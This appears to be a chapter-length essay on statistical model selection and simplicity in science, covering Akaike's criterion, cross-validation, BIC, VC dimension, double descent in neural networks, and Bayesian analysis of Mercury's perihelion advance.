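In practice nobody knows the true pattern, so scientists need a way to estimate from the fitted data alone how well a formula will predict. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike found one in the early 1970s. His method uses the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data according to a theory with its parameters set at particular values. Statisticians usually work with its natural logarithm, the log-likelihood. In the examples here the log-likelihood is negative, and the closer it is to zero, the better the fit.

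Norton explains the method with coins. Suppose a fair coin lands heads 42 times in 100 tosses. The true chance of heads, 0.5, gives these tosses a log-likelihood of −69.31. The chance that fits them best, 0.42, gives −68.03, which is better. If the next 100 tosses contain 55 heads, 0.42 gives −72.23, which is worse than the −69.31 that 0.5 gives again.

Over many such sets of tosses, the fitted chance does better than the true chance by half a unit, on average, on the tosses from which it came. On new tosses it does worse by half a unit. So the log-likelihood of the fitted data overstates the fitted chance's performance on new data by one unit. Norton extends this to *d* parameters by dividing the tosses into *d* batches, each with its own unknown chance of heads. Each batch adds another unit. The correction is therefore to subtract one for every parameter:

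Akaike's score = log-likelihood − *k*

This is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC. The model with the highest score should predict best, though most textbooks multiply the score by −2, so the lowest is best. When measurement errors are bell-shaped and of known size, AIC agrees with the least-squares result above, because one unit of log-likelihood corresponds to 2*s*² of total squared error.

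Suppose one model has a log-likelihood of −20 with two parameters and another has −18.5 with five. The larger model fits better, but subtracting the number of parameters gives scores of −22 and −23.5, so the smaller one should predict better. On average, three useless parameters would raise the log-likelihood by 1.5 just by fitting errors, which is exactly how much the larger model gained.

The derivation requires a large data set and assumes that some setting of the parameters gives the truth. Norton notes that the second assumption is awkward, because it must be false for at least one of any two competing models that share no hypotheses.

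### Cross-validation

Cross-validation estimates accuracy on new data more directly, by hiding some of the data during fitting. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) sets out the usual procedure:

1. Divide the data into equal parts, often five or ten.
2. Set one part aside and fit each candidate model to the rest.
3. Measure how far each fitted model misses the part set aside.
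4. Repeat until every part has been set aside once, and average the errors for each model.
5. Choose the model with the smallest average and fit it again to all the data.

Galileo's data set is so small that each part has to be a single measurement. The next table gives each polynomial's typical miss, in punti, when it is fitted to all seven measurements and when it predicts each measurement from the other six. The typical miss is the square root of the average squared miss.

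| Polynomial | Free parameters | Typical miss, all seven fitted | Typical miss, each predicted from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 28.5 | 45.0 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 10.3 | 27.9 |
| Cubic | 4 | 2.6 | 12.5 |
| Fourth-degree | 5 | 1.3 | 26.4 |
| Fifth-degree | 6 | 0.6 | 70.6 |

Each added parameter improves the fit, but the predictions improve only up to the cubic and then get worse. The fifth-degree curve through the first six measurements predicts 389 punti for a height of 1,000, but the ball went 573. The sixth-degree polynomial is left out because six points are too few to determine it.

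That one bad prediction accounts for most of the fifth-degree curve's score. It is an extrapolation, since 1,000 was Galileo's greatest height, so the score would overstate the error for someone who only wanted to predict more runs from the same seven heights. *The use of cross validation in the analysis of designed experiments* (2025) reports that the statistician Leo Breiman argued that cross-validation overestimates the error when the experimenter has fixed the points of measurement.

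Each row of the table averages the misses of seven slightly different curves. None of these is the curve a scientist would finally use, which is fitted to all seven measurements. The procedure therefore evaluates what *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* (2025) calls a "modeling strategy", not a single curve. According to *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* (2026), statisticians still lack a principled way to choose how many parts to divide the data into.

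### Predicting well and finding the true model

Akaike's criterion can lead to the wrong model even when there is plenty of data. In the coin example, the fair-coin hypothesis scores higher whenever there are between 43 and 57 heads in 100 tosses. A fair coin gives a result outside that range about 13% of the time, and the criterion then leads to a model with a parameter that the coin does not need. With a million tosses, this error still occurs about 16% of the time, but it does little damage to predictions because a chance estimated from that many tosses will be very close to 0.5.

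The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), published by Gideon Schwarz in 1978, is meant to identify the true model. It subtracts (*k*/2) × ln *n* in place of *k*, so the penalty for each parameter grows with the amount of data. For 100 tosses the penalty is 2.3 units per parameter, and the fair-coin hypothesis scores higher when there are between 40 and 60 heads. With a million tosses, BIC would wrongly reject a fair coin in only about 2 of every 10,000 sets of tosses. *Model Selection Techniques* (2018) explains that if the true model is among the candidates, BIC will find the smallest version of it once there are enough data.

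BIC can also exclude a parameter that would have helped. If the true chance of heads is 0.58, the fitted chance after 100 tosses usually predicts better than 0.5, yet BIC scores the fair coin higher about seven times in ten. Akaike's criterion and BIC can also favour different models. If a model with two parameters has a log-likelihood of −20 on 100 observations and a model with five has −16.5, Akaike's scores are −22 and −21.5, which favour the larger model, while the BIC scores are about −24.6 and −28, which favour the smaller. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) cites a proof by Yuhong Yang that, for fitting curves to data with errors, no criterion can have both BIC's reliability in finding the true model and the best possible guarantee of accuracy.

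### Does this solve the curve-fitting problem?

Infinitely many curves pass through or near any set of points, and philosophers have long asked what justifies choosing a smooth, simple one. The usual answers relied on something outside the data, such as prior probabilities, a background theory, or simplicity itself. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories...* (1994) that Akaike had found a better answer. His theorem can be used to estimate from the data how accurately each family of curves will predict. A family with fewer parameters is often expected to predict better because it fits less of the noise, and this doesn't require assuming that nature is simple.

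Forster and Sober applied the same reasoning to theories that unify different phenomena and to theories that avoid ad hoc repairs. A unified theory uses one parameter where its rivals use several, so it has less freedom to fit errors in the data. They thought this also helped explain why Copernicus's astronomy was preferable to Ptolemy's.

Norton accepts the result for curves but objects to applying it more widely. Akaike's penalty corrects for random error, and Norton argues that the case for Copernicus did not depend essentially on random error. The sums for Mars, Jupiter and Saturn support his argument. Ptolemy could match those counts exactly, but his theory gave no reason for them, and a penalty for fitting errors does not correct that fault.

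A false hypothesis can score higher than a true one. Suppose a coin's true chance of heads is 0.51. The hypothesis that the coin is fair is false, and the hypothesis that it has some fixed chance of heads is true. But a chance estimated from 100 tosses will typically be wrong by about 0.05, whereas 0.5 is wrong by only 0.01. The false hypothesis therefore predicts better, and Akaike's criterion will usually favour it. That is the right result for someone who wants accurate predictions, but it misleads someone who wants to know whether the coin is fair. When the choice is between a small false model and a larger true one, Norton cannot be right that the criterion is designed to find the truth. His reason is that its derivation assumes the truth lies within the model.

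Accuracy here also means accuracy on further data from the same process and over the same range. In Galileo's case, cross-validation favours the cubic, which gives 648 punti for a height of 1,200. The fourth-degree curve, whose score is twice as bad, gives 594, which happens to be much closer to the 599 of the correct law. Above a height of about 1,500, the cubic puts the ball beyond the limit of 888 punti. The philosophers Wayne Myrvold and William Harper have described similar failures of Akaike's criterion. Norton replies that we should expect such failures when the truth lies outside the models being compared. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it helps scientists little, because they seldom know whether the truth is among the candidates.

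Counting parameters can go wrong in another way. Someone who has seen 42 heads in 100 tosses might propose, as a theory with no free parameters, that the chance of heads is 0.42. This theory scores −68.03, with nothing to subtract, which is better than the fair coin's −69.31 and the −69.03 of the model that counts the chance of heads as an adjustable parameter. Norton gives a general recipe for such models, in which one fits a parameter and then declares its value fixed. The formula doesn't show that the value came from the data, so one has to know this separately, a point that Hitchcock and Sober have used to defend a form of predictivism. The philosopher Scott De Vito raised a related worry, that a theory may look simple in one vocabulary and complicated in another. Forster answered that a new vocabulary does not change the number of adjustable parameters. This answers De Vito's objection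 but doesn't solve the coin problem, because fixing the chance of heads at 0.42 does change that number.

Norton concludes that simplicity is not in itself a reason to prefer a theory and that, where preferring the simpler theory works, the preference is a proxy for particular facts about the case. For Akaike's criterion, these are the assumptions about how the data arose. Galileo's experiments support Norton's conclusion. In another version, Galileo fixed a horizontal shelf to the end of the ramp, so that the ball left it moving horizontally. By the laws of motion, the distance is then proportional to the square root of the height, and Dickey and Arnold found that distance = 47.086 × √height comes within two per cent of all five measurements. This formula has one free parameter, and nobody would have found it by starting with a polynomial in the height and removing terms.

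## When counting parameters misleads

Akaike's criterion subtracts the same amount for every free parameter, whatever the parameter does. Physicists have a blunter rule of the same kind, which goes back to a 1953 conversation. Freeman Dyson, then a young professor at Cornell, went to Chicago to show Enrico Fermi graphs of his students' calculations of how particles called mesons scatter off protons, based on a theory of the strong nuclear force. The calculations agreed pretty well with Fermi's measurements. Dyson (2004) recalled that Fermi asked how many arbitrary parameters they used. When Dyson said four, Fermi replied that his friend John von Neumann used to say that he could fit an elephant with four parameters, and with five could "make him wiggle his trunk".

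Dyson's group soon moved on to other work. Fifty years later, Dyson thought Fermi had been right, because mesons and protons consist of quarks, and no theory of the strong force that left them out could have been adequate. But Fermi had objected to where the four parameters came from as well as how many there were. They came from procedures for cutting off calculations that did not converge, and he saw no solid physics or mathematics behind them.

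### Elephants and single numbers

Several people have since tried to draw the elephant. A sum of waves can describe a closed outline, with each wave adding finer detail and the strengths of the waves serving as the parameters. An attempt in 1975 needed about 30 terms. Mayer, Khairy and Howard (2010), in *Drawing an elephant with four complex parameters*, used four complex numbers and compared the finer waves to Ptolemy's epicycles. A complex number is a pair of ordinary numbers, so Jin and Yuan (2024), in *Fitting an Elephant with Four non-Zero Parameters*, count eight parameters in that drawing, or twenty including those that equal zero.

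Jin and Yuan drew the elephant from the front, where its symmetry removes half of the possible terms. Their curve has four waves, but it also uses the drawing's average radius and includes four more waves whose strength is zero. They admit that the problem is trivial without rules about which curves to start from, since one could define an "elephant" curve with no parameters.

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued in 2018 that one parameter is always enough. Suppose three measurements are 0.37, 0.82 and 0.15. Writing their digits in a row gives the single number α = 0.378215. To get the measurements back, number them 0, 1 and 2, and use the rule

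*y* = 100^*x* × α, without the part before the decimal point

where *x* is the number of the measurement. For *x* = 0 the rule gives 0.378215. For *x* = 1 it gives 37.8215, which becomes 0.8215, and for *x* = 2 it gives 3782.15, which becomes 0.15. The first two decimals are the original data. A thousand measurements would only need a longer α.

The jump at each whole number makes this rule look contrived, but Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, gives a smooth formula that works in the same way:

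*y* = sin²(2^(*x*τ) × arcsin √α)

Here τ is the number of binary digits to keep for each measurement. Boué changed only α to produce outlines of animals, small colour pictures and a recording of a voice saying "Hello world". Akaike's criterion would subtract one unit for α, as it does for a coin's chance of heads.

The formula works only if α is extremely precise. With eight binary digits for each value, 50 values need an α of about 120 decimal places, and 1,000 values need about 2,400. If a scientist could set α to only three decimal places, the formula would fit one measurement and lose the rest. By contrast, three figures of a wavelength fix every fringe in the two-slit and single-slit patterns. The six digits of α give back only the six digits that went in. For a fourth measurement, the rule gives the seventh and eighth digits of α, which the first three measurements do not determine,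 so the formula fits the data perfectly but predicts no new measurements.

### How many observations can refute a theory?

For theories that sort things into two classes, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proposed measuring flexibility by the labels a theory can produce, not by its number of parameters. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the largest number of points that can be arranged so that, however each point is labelled plus or minus, some version of the theory gives exactly those labels.

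The theory that a straight line on a graph of height against weight separates women from men has a VC dimension of three. Three points that form a triangle can be labelled plus or minus in eight ways, and in each case a line can separate the pluses from the minuses. No arrangement of four points can be separated under every labelling. If the four points form a square, for example, no line works when the two points on one diagonal are plus and the other two are minus.

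The measure is useful because it limits how far a fitted rule's accuracy can fall on fresh data. In one standard form of the result, with a probability of 95 per cent,

error rate on fresh data ≤ error rate on fitted data + √{[*h*(ln(2*n*/*h*) + 1) + ln 80] / *n*}

where *h* is the VC dimension and *n* the number of fitted observations. For the straight line, the last term is about 16 percentage points with 1,000 people and about 6 with 10,000. The fresh data must come from the same population as the old. If the VC dimension is infinite, there is no such guarantee.

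Popper had proposed a similar count in 1934. His dimension of a theory is the largest number *d* such that no set of *d* observations can refute it, although some sets of *d* + 1 can. He took the number of free parameters as a sign of this dimension. Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009), in *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory*, point out that Popper's dimension differs from the VC dimension. For the straight line, Popper's is two, because three points in a row, labelled plus, minus, plus, can refute it. If the data include height, weight and waist size, and the theory is that a flat surface separates the sexes, the VC dimension rises to four but Popper's stays at two. The theory would be refuted by a woman who weighs 60 kilograms, is 160 centimetres tall and measures 80 centimetres round the waist, together with a man at 70, 170 and 90 and a woman at 80, 180 and 100.

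The VC dimension depends on the arrangement of observations that the theory can fit most easily, and Popper's dimension on the arrangement that can most easily refute it. Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, accordingly motivate the VC dimension by imagining a proponent who presents experiments in a theory's favour to a sceptical audience. Seldin and Schölkopf, in *On the Relations and Differences between Popper Dimension, Exclusion Dimension and VC-Dimension*, suggest that the two measures differ because a scientist trying to refute a theory chooses what to observe, whereas the statistical guarantee is for someone who takes whatever data arrive.

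Both measures separate flexibility from the number of parameters. For example, a rule with one parameter, *b*, labels a point at position *x* plus if sin(*bx*) is positive and minus if it is negative. Setting *b* to 1011π labels the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 minus, plus, minus. The digits before the final 1, read from right to left, give the labels, with 1 for minus and 0 for plus. Each further point, at 0.0001 and so on, needs one more digit, so the rule's VC dimension is infinite. Popper had called waves of this kind simple. Corfield and colleagues say that the rule can match any labels on any finite set of points, which is too strong, since no value of *b* labels points at 1, 2, 3 and 4 as plus, plus, minus, plus. A critic could therefore refute the rule with four observations at those points, which fits Popper's view that such waves are simple.

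### More parameters than data

A theory can also have a huge number of parameters and predict well. Neural networks are formulas with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer changes step by step to reduce the errors on a set of examples. Many have more weights than examples and fit the examples exactly, including mistakes in the data. They are still often very accurate on new cases, although the argument against the sixth-degree curve through Galileo's points implies that they should predict badly. For models this flexible, the VC guarantee is usually too weak to put a useful limit on the errors on new cases.

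Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, measured the error on new data as models grew past the size at which they fit their training data exactly. In one experiment, they fitted 10,000 images of handwritten digits with sums of waves of random frequencies, and increased the number of waves. The error on new images first fell and then rose, as expected from the textbook account. With 10,000 waves, the model fitted every training image but could not classify new ones. With still more waves, the error fell again, to below its earlier minimum. They called this pattern double descent and also found it in small neural networks and collections of decision trees.

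Beyond the peak, infinitely many settings of the parameters fit the data exactly, so the fitting procedure needs a rule for choosing one. Belkin and colleagues chose the setting with the smallest sum of squared parameters. They illustrate the effect by fitting ten points with curves built from simple bent lines. The curve is jagged with 40 bent lines and much smoother with 4,000, because having more of them allows gentler curves through the same points.

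The arithmetic is simplest when the result depends on *k* independent inputs that all have the same bell-shaped spread, and the fit uses all of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this model as one of the cleanest solvable examples of double descent. With *n* measurements, the fitted errors still add *s*²*k*/(*n* − *k* − 1) to the average squared miss on new data while *k* is below *n* − 1. Once *k* is above *n* + 1, the smallest-squares fit adds *s*²*n*/(*k* − *n* − 1). For 100 measurements and *s*² = 1:

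| Free parameters | Added by fitted errors | Average share of the pattern missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 |
| 98 | 98 | 0 |
| 102 | 100 | 2% |
| 110 | 11 | 9% |
| 200 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% |

With about 100 parameters, hardly any fits match the data exactly, and the parameters must take extreme values to reproduce every error. With 1,000 parameters, the fit spreads each error thinly over many of them. A new case combines the parameters differently, so the errors nearly cancel. Fitting the errors exactly then does little harm, which statisticians call benign overfitting.

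The last column shows that the same thin spreading loses most of the pattern when every input matters equally. The procedure works well if a few strong inputs account for most of the pattern, because small parameters are enough to capture it. So extra parameters help when the preference built into the fitting suits the problem, as a preference for smooth functions evidently suits images of digits. This agrees with Norton's view that a successful preference for simplicity stands in for facts about the case.

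Wilson (2025) argues more generally, in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, that one can avoid overfitting either by allowing only a few simple formulas or by allowing a great many and favouring, without requiring, the simpler ones that fit. A polynomial of degree 1,000 can avoid overfitting in the second way. In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) show polynomials fitted to data from a cubic curve. Those of degree 3 and degree 1,000 predict well, while those of degree 1 and degree 20 do not.

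Researchers still disagree about what causes the peak in large networks. *eGAD! double descent is explained by Generalized Aliasing Decomposition* (2024) attributes it to the part of the pattern that a model leaves out. The fit wrongly assigns this part to the terms the model includes, and the mistake is greatest where the fit first becomes exact. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) attribute the peak to relying on a single fitted setting of the parameters. They trained networks to sort small photographs into ten categories after replacing a fifth of the labels with random ones. Single networks showed the usual peak, but there was no pronounced peak when they averaged the probabilities from many settings that fitted the data.

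They then made all the labels random, so that there was nothing to learn. The best possible answer gives each category a probability of one tenth, for an error of 2.303. At one size near the peak, the average of many settings also scored 2.303, while single networks scored 8.659 because they gave confident answers that were usually wrong. This is good evidence that much of the error at the peak comes from relying on one setting. Cheng and Spiegel nevertheless write that the reason for double descent is still not well understood in general.

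Some networks fit the noise in their data and still predict well, which is called benign overfitting. Whether they have overfitted depends on the definition. *What is overfitting?* distinguishes two. Under the first, a model overfits when its error on fresh data differs greatly from its error on the data it was fitted to. Under the second, it overfits when a simpler model would have predicted better. Benign overfitting is puzzling only to people who expect simpler models to predict better. The second definition is closer to what a scientist needs to know, but applying it requires a comparison with particular simpler models, and counting the network's weights is not enough.

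Dubova and colleagues distinguish models that are simple because they have few meaningful components, such as causes or mechanisms, from models that are simple because they can match few possible patterns of data. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of electrons and light, has many components but makes extremely precise predictions, so it is complex in the first sense and simple in the second. The one-parameter elephant is the opposite. Only the second sense matters for how easily data could contradict a theory.

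They conclude that a general preference for simple models can hold science back. A simple model built on sound assumptions predicts reliably from few data, and they note little evidence that complex models do better at forecasting court decisions on reoffending. But if its assumptions are wrong, a simple model can't capture the pattern however much data is used. They recommend judging the whole procedure, including how the fitting chooses among parameter settings. They say it is still an open question how well very complex models do in entirely new situations. They also suggest starting with a complex model and then simplifying it. Psychologists did this with about 40 million answers to moral dilemmas, first fitting a large machine-learning model and then using it to improve a theory with fewer parts.

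### Do neural networks predict or accommodate?

Engineers call every output of a trained network a prediction. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, argue that most correct outputs are closer to accommodation. They apply the philosopher Roger White's version of the distinction between prediction and accommodation to training, which selects one setting of a network's weights from all those its design permits. On this view, a correct output is an accommodation if training selected the network to give that output for that input.

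This seems to make every correct answer about a new image a prediction. Pizzochero and Ratti reply that training selects a network for the patterns in its examples, not for each example separately. They take the idea of a pattern from Daniel Dennett, who held that data contain a real pattern if they can be described more briefly than by listing every data point. If a new image has the same patterns as the training images, training has in effect already selected the answer.

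To illustrate this, they trained a network to recognise breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using up to 32,000 small images of tissue from a hospital in Nijmegen. They tested it on images from two slides they had kept out of training, and on all 34,904 images from a second Dutch hospital, which prepared and stained its slides differently. They measured the probability that the network would score a randomly chosen cancerous image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing would give 0.5. The network scored 0.98 on images from the first hospital and 0.94 on those from the second.

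Pizzochero and Ratti call the correct answers in the first hospital pure accommodation, at least in the ideal case where new images arise in exactly the same way as the old ones. The answers in the second hospital are a mixture of accommodation and prediction, because the images share the signs of cancer with the training images but not the staining. Pure prediction would need an image that shared no pattern with the training images, so a correct answer would be luck.

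They measure the mixture with a prediction score. Inside the network, each image becomes a list of 512 numbers, and images that the network treats alike have similar lists. The score is the average distance from a new image's list to the ten closest lists from the training images, scaled so that 0 means a match and 1 means that the lists have nothing in common. In the second hospital, the median score was 0.11 for correct answers and 0.19 for wrong ones. Among correct answers, the network was also less confident when the score was higher. So the network tended to fail on images less like its training images, where its answers would have been most like predictions.

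They repeated the measurement with ESM-2, a network with 650 million weights that fills in missing parts of protein sequences. They hid 15 per cent of each of 300 protein sequences that had entered a database about five years after the network's training data ended. The median score of its 5,583 correct answers was 0.17, again using the ten closest training examples.

These low scores are weaker evidence than they look. Training pushes cancerous images together inside the network, so a correctly classified image is likely to land near others of its class, whichever hospital it came from. The score also barely separates the two hospitals, although the first hospital's answers are supposed to be pure accommodation and the second's a mixture. The median is 0.10 for both hospitals when only the closest image is used, and 0.18 for the first and 0.19 for the second when the closest thousand are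 used.

A more serious worry is that the argument would turn ordinary physics into accommodation too. General relativity predicted the bending of starlight, but Einstein already knew data that reflected gravity's effects. Pizzochero and Ratti answer that scientists select a theory partly by principles that do not come from the data it fits. Einstein relied on the equivalence principle, according to which gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and on the requirement that the laws take the same form in all coordinates. Part of the theory's prediction about starlight comes from these principles rather than from earlier data. By contrast, a network's design is general-purpose, so nearly everything it predicts about a new case comes from its training data.

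The answer works for Einstein but not for Balmer, who had no principle from which to derive his formula. By Pizzochero and Ratti's criterion, the formula's success with five further hydrogen lines should count largely as accommodation, because they follow the same pattern as the four he had fitted. Yet any of the five could have failed to fit, so their agreement with the formula was good evidence for it. Principles are also less separate from data than the answer requires. Physicists trusted the equivalence principle partly because experiments had shown that all bodies fall alike.

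Pizzochero and Ratti hold that a trained network like theirs can be strongly supported without pure prediction, by staying accurate when the circumstances change. A network that had learned how cancer looks only under the first hospital's stain could have scored 0.98 there, but it would probably have done badly at the second. Their network's 0.94 at the second hospital is therefore better evidence that it recognises cancer than its 0.98 at the first. Whewell similarly ranked success with a new kind of fact above success with more facts of the old kind.

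## Why a theory that could have fitted anything gains little

The probabilities that a theory gives to all the possible results of an experiment must add up to one. A theory that allows many results can give each only a small share, so it gains little support when one of them occurs. We don't need to count parameters to see why flexibility weakens the support a theory gets from fitting the data.

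Jefferys and Berger illustrate the point with a trick that publishers of mathematical tables used. A number ending in 5 can be rounded up or down, so a publisher could choose at random and use the pattern to catch copyists. Suppose a table of sines contains 100 such numbers, and a competitor's table matches all 100 choices. If the competitor did his own calculations, he could have produced any of 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, so the probability of this one was about one in 10³⁰. If he copied, the match was certain. The hypothesis that he worked independently is compatible with his table, but it gains little support from the match because it is equally compatible with every other pattern.

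### Averaging over the parameter

When a theory has a free parameter, the probability of the data depends on the parameter's value. Bayesian statisticians, who treat probability as a degree of confidence and revise it as evidence comes in, deal with this by averaging. They first spread a total probability of one over the parameter's possible values, according to how plausible each value is before the data. This is the prior distribution. The marginal likelihood is the average of the likelihood over it:

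*Z* = ∫ *L*(θ) *p*(θ) dθ

where θ is the parameter, *L*(θ) the likelihood and *p*(θ) the prior distribution. The Bayes factor is one theory's marginal likelihood divided by another's. If you multiply it by the odds you gave the first theory before the data, you get the odds you should give it afterwards.

Consider again the coin that lands heads 42 times in 100 tosses. The probability of this result is 0.022 for a fair coin and 0.081 for a coin whose chance of heads is 0.42. Suppose a theory leaves the chance open and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible beforehand. Averaged over those values, each number of heads from 0 to 100 has the same probability, 1/101 or 0.0099. The Bayes factor is therefore about 2.3 in favour of the fair coin, even though the open theory's best-fitting value, 0.42, makes the result 3.6 times as probable as a fair coin does.

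The Occam factor is the marginal likelihood divided by the likelihood at the best-fitting value, here 0.0099/0.081, or about an eighth. It is roughly the fraction of the allowed values that fit the data well. More tosses narrow that fraction, which is why the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion grows with the number of tosses. Both methods favor the fair coin when there are between 40 and 60 heads.

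This method penalises the rule that stores measurements in the digits of a single number α much more heavily than Akaike's does. To reproduce 0.37, 0.82 and 0.15, α must lie between 0.378215 and 0.378216, which is a millionth of the range from 0 to 1. The resulting Occam factor of a millionth takes nearly 14 units off the log-likelihood, whereas Akaike's criterion takes off one. A parameter that the data leave undetermined incurs no penalty under this method, because all its values fit equally well.

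The marginal likelihood penalises flexibility even when both theories start with equal probability, so this penalty does not depend on a preference for simple theories. Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed such a preference in 1921, when they argued that laws with fewer parameters should start with a higher probability. But like Akaike's criterion, the marginal likelihood does not penalise fixing the chance of heads at 0.42 after seeing the tosses. A Bayesian has to account for that by giving the 0.42 theory lower starting odds, because before the tosses nobody had more reason to pick 0.42 than 0.41 or 0.57.

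### Mercury's missing 43 arc-seconds

The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun, its perihelion, moves slowly forward from one orbit to the next. Berche and Medina (2024) break down this advance in *The advance of Mercury's perihelion*. Seen from the Earth, it is 5,599.7 arc-seconds a century (a degree is 3,600 arc-seconds). The slow wobble of the Earth's axis, which shifts the direction astronomers measure from, accounts for 5,025.6 of these. The pull of the other planets accounts for about 531.5, more than half of it due to Venus. Newton's theory leaves the remaining 43 or so unexplained. At 43 arc-seconds a century, the orbit would take three million years to make one extra turn.

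The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier, who had located Neptune from irregularities in the motion of Uranus, suggested that another unseen planet lay inside Mercury's orbit. Astronomers named it Vulcan and several reported seeing it, but nobody could confirm the sightings. Le Verrier gave it about a seventeenth of Mercury's mass. Pogossian (2022), in *Vulcan and Anomalous Displacement of Mercury's Perihelion*, calculates that a planet of that mass, even on the most favourable stable orbit, would add only about 1.6 arc-seconds a century. To supply all 43 arc-seconds, it would need about 1.6 times Mercury's mass, which would make it as easy to see as Mercury. Spacecraft searches have found nothing there more than about six kilometres across.

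Other astronomers proposed rings of matter around the Sun, or a Sun slightly flattened by its rotation. Nineteenth-century instruments could have detected a large enough flattening, and Jeffreys argued in 1921 that there was not enough matter for the rings.

The American astronomer Asaph Hall changed the law of gravity instead. Newton's force weakens with the square of the distance, so the exponent is 2. If the exponent is 2 + δ, the perihelion advances on each orbit by a fraction δ/2 of a full turn. A full turn is 1,296,000 arc-seconds and Mercury makes 415 orbits a century, so an exponent of 2.00000016 gives

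0.00000008 × 1,296,000 × 415 = 43 arc-seconds a century

Hall had only one number to choose, the exponent, and he chose it to fit Mercury, but it also affected every other orbit. Berche and Medina note that it spoiled the results for the other planets. The Moon provided an even sharper test. It goes round the Earth about 1,337 times a century, so with Hall's exponent its closest point to the Earth should have advanced by an extra 139 arc-seconds in that time. In 1903 Ernest Brown compared his detailed theory of the Moon's motion with observations and concluded that the exponent could exceed 2 by at most about 0.00000004, a quarter of what Mercury required.

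Einstein published the general theory of relativity in 1915. It gives an advance on each orbit, as an angle in radians, of

6π*GM* / (*c*²*p*)

where *G* is the constant of gravity, *M* the Sun's mass, *c* the speed of light and *p* a length that measures the size of the orbit, 55.46 million kilometres for Mercury. Physicists had measured all of these for other purposes. The formula gives 43.0 arc-seconds a century, and nothing in it can be changed to suit Mercury. The answer could easily have been wrong. Early attempts to derive the advance from special relativity, which does not include gravity, gave about a sixth of the observed value, and Gunnar Nordström's rival theory of gravity gave the same amount in the wrong direction.

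### The odds on relativity

Jefferys and Berger calculated how strongly this success favoured relativity, using figures from a 1921 paper by Charles Lane Poor, an astronomer who opposed relativity and still believed in the rings. Poor gave the unexplained advance as 41.6 arc-seconds a century, with an uncertainty equivalent to a standard deviation of 2.0, and relativity's prediction as 42.9. If relativity is right, measurements should follow a bell curve centred on 42.9 with that standard deviation. The height of the curve at 41.6, called the probability density, is 0.16. A perfect match would have given only 0.20.

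The rival is Newton's theory with some adjustable addition, such as a ring or a changed exponent. Jefferys and Berger used a bell curve centred on zero for the size of the deviation, because Newton's theory had worked so well that small deviations were more plausible than large ones, and a deviation could in principle go either way. They set the standard deviation at 50 because an effect as large as 100 would probably have shown up in the orbits of Venus, the Earth and Mars. With the measurement error included, the density at 41.6 is 0.0056. The Bayes factor in favour of relativity is 0.16/0.0056, or about 28.6. Someone who had thought the two theories equally probable should now give relativity a probability of about 97 per cent.

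The width of 50 is a judgement, and other widths give different results:

| Width of the adjusted theory's range | Bayes factor for relativity |
|---|---|
| 10 | 17,000 |
| 20 | 69 |
| 41.6 | 27.8 |
| 50 | 28.6 |
| 100 | 44 |
| 500 | 203 |

If the range is narrow, 41.6 lies far out on the tail of the curve, and if it is wide, most of the theory's probability falls on values that did not occur. The Bayes factor in favor of relativity is smallest when the width is about 41.6, where it is still nearly 28.

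Jefferys and Berger then dropped the bell curve. They assumed only that the adjusted theory's prior distribution is symmetrical about zero and never rises with distance from it. The Bayes factor for relativity is then at least

√(2/π) × [*D* + √(2 ln(*D* + 1.2))] × e^(−*d*²/2)

where *D* = 20.8 is the distance of the measurement from zero in units of its error, and *d* = 0.65 is its distance from relativity's prediction. This comes to 15. The adjusted theory does best with an even spread from about −46 to +46 arc-seconds, just wide enough to take in the measurement.

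The symmetry matters a good deal, because a planet inside Mercury's orbit can only push the perihelion forward. A supporter of Vulcan therefore need not put half the probability on backward motion, and the minimum falls to about 7.5. A supporter of Hall who treated the exponent 2.00000016 as a fixed law of nature would predict 43 arc-seconds, almost exactly what relativity predicts, so the Bayes factor between the two would be about 1. The Moon's motion counts against Hall's law, as does the fact that he did not derive the exponent from any theory.

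### How much depends on the range?

In the table, the Bayes factor for relativity grows as the adjusted theory's range widens, although the measurement stays the same. Choosing 500 instead of 50 makes the factor seven times larger. Critics of Bayesian methods regard this as a serious fault, but Akaike's penalty does not depend on any range.

The objection does little harm in Mercury's case. The other planets limit the range and zero is a natural centre, so one can report the case that best suits the adjusted theory. Many theories have no such limits. If a theory doesn't constrain the size of a parameter, the theory's marginal likelihood depends on a choice that scientists have to make, and two careful groups can choose differently.

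### Evidence that everyone already knows

The philosopher Clark Glymour raised a different difficulty in 1980. Bayes's theorem gives the probability of a theory *T* after someone learns the evidence *E*:

*P*(*T* given *E*) = *P*(*T*) × *P*(*E* given *T*) / *P*(*E*)

When Einstein explained Mercury's advance, astronomers had known about it for more than fifty years. Someone who already knows *E* gives it a probability of one, with or without *T*. The fraction is then one divided by one, so the probability of *T* does not change. By this argument no known fact can support a new theory, even if nobody used the fact in building it. Yet physicists, including Einstein, took Mercury's advance as strong support for general relativity.

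One reply is to ask how probable the evidence would have been to someone who knew everything else. Jefferys and Berger do this when they insist on working out the adjusted theory's predictions before looking at the data. But such a person can be hard to imagine. Without Mercury's anomaly, astronomers would have had less reason to consider rings or altered exponents, so it is unclear what range they would have given for the unexplained advance.

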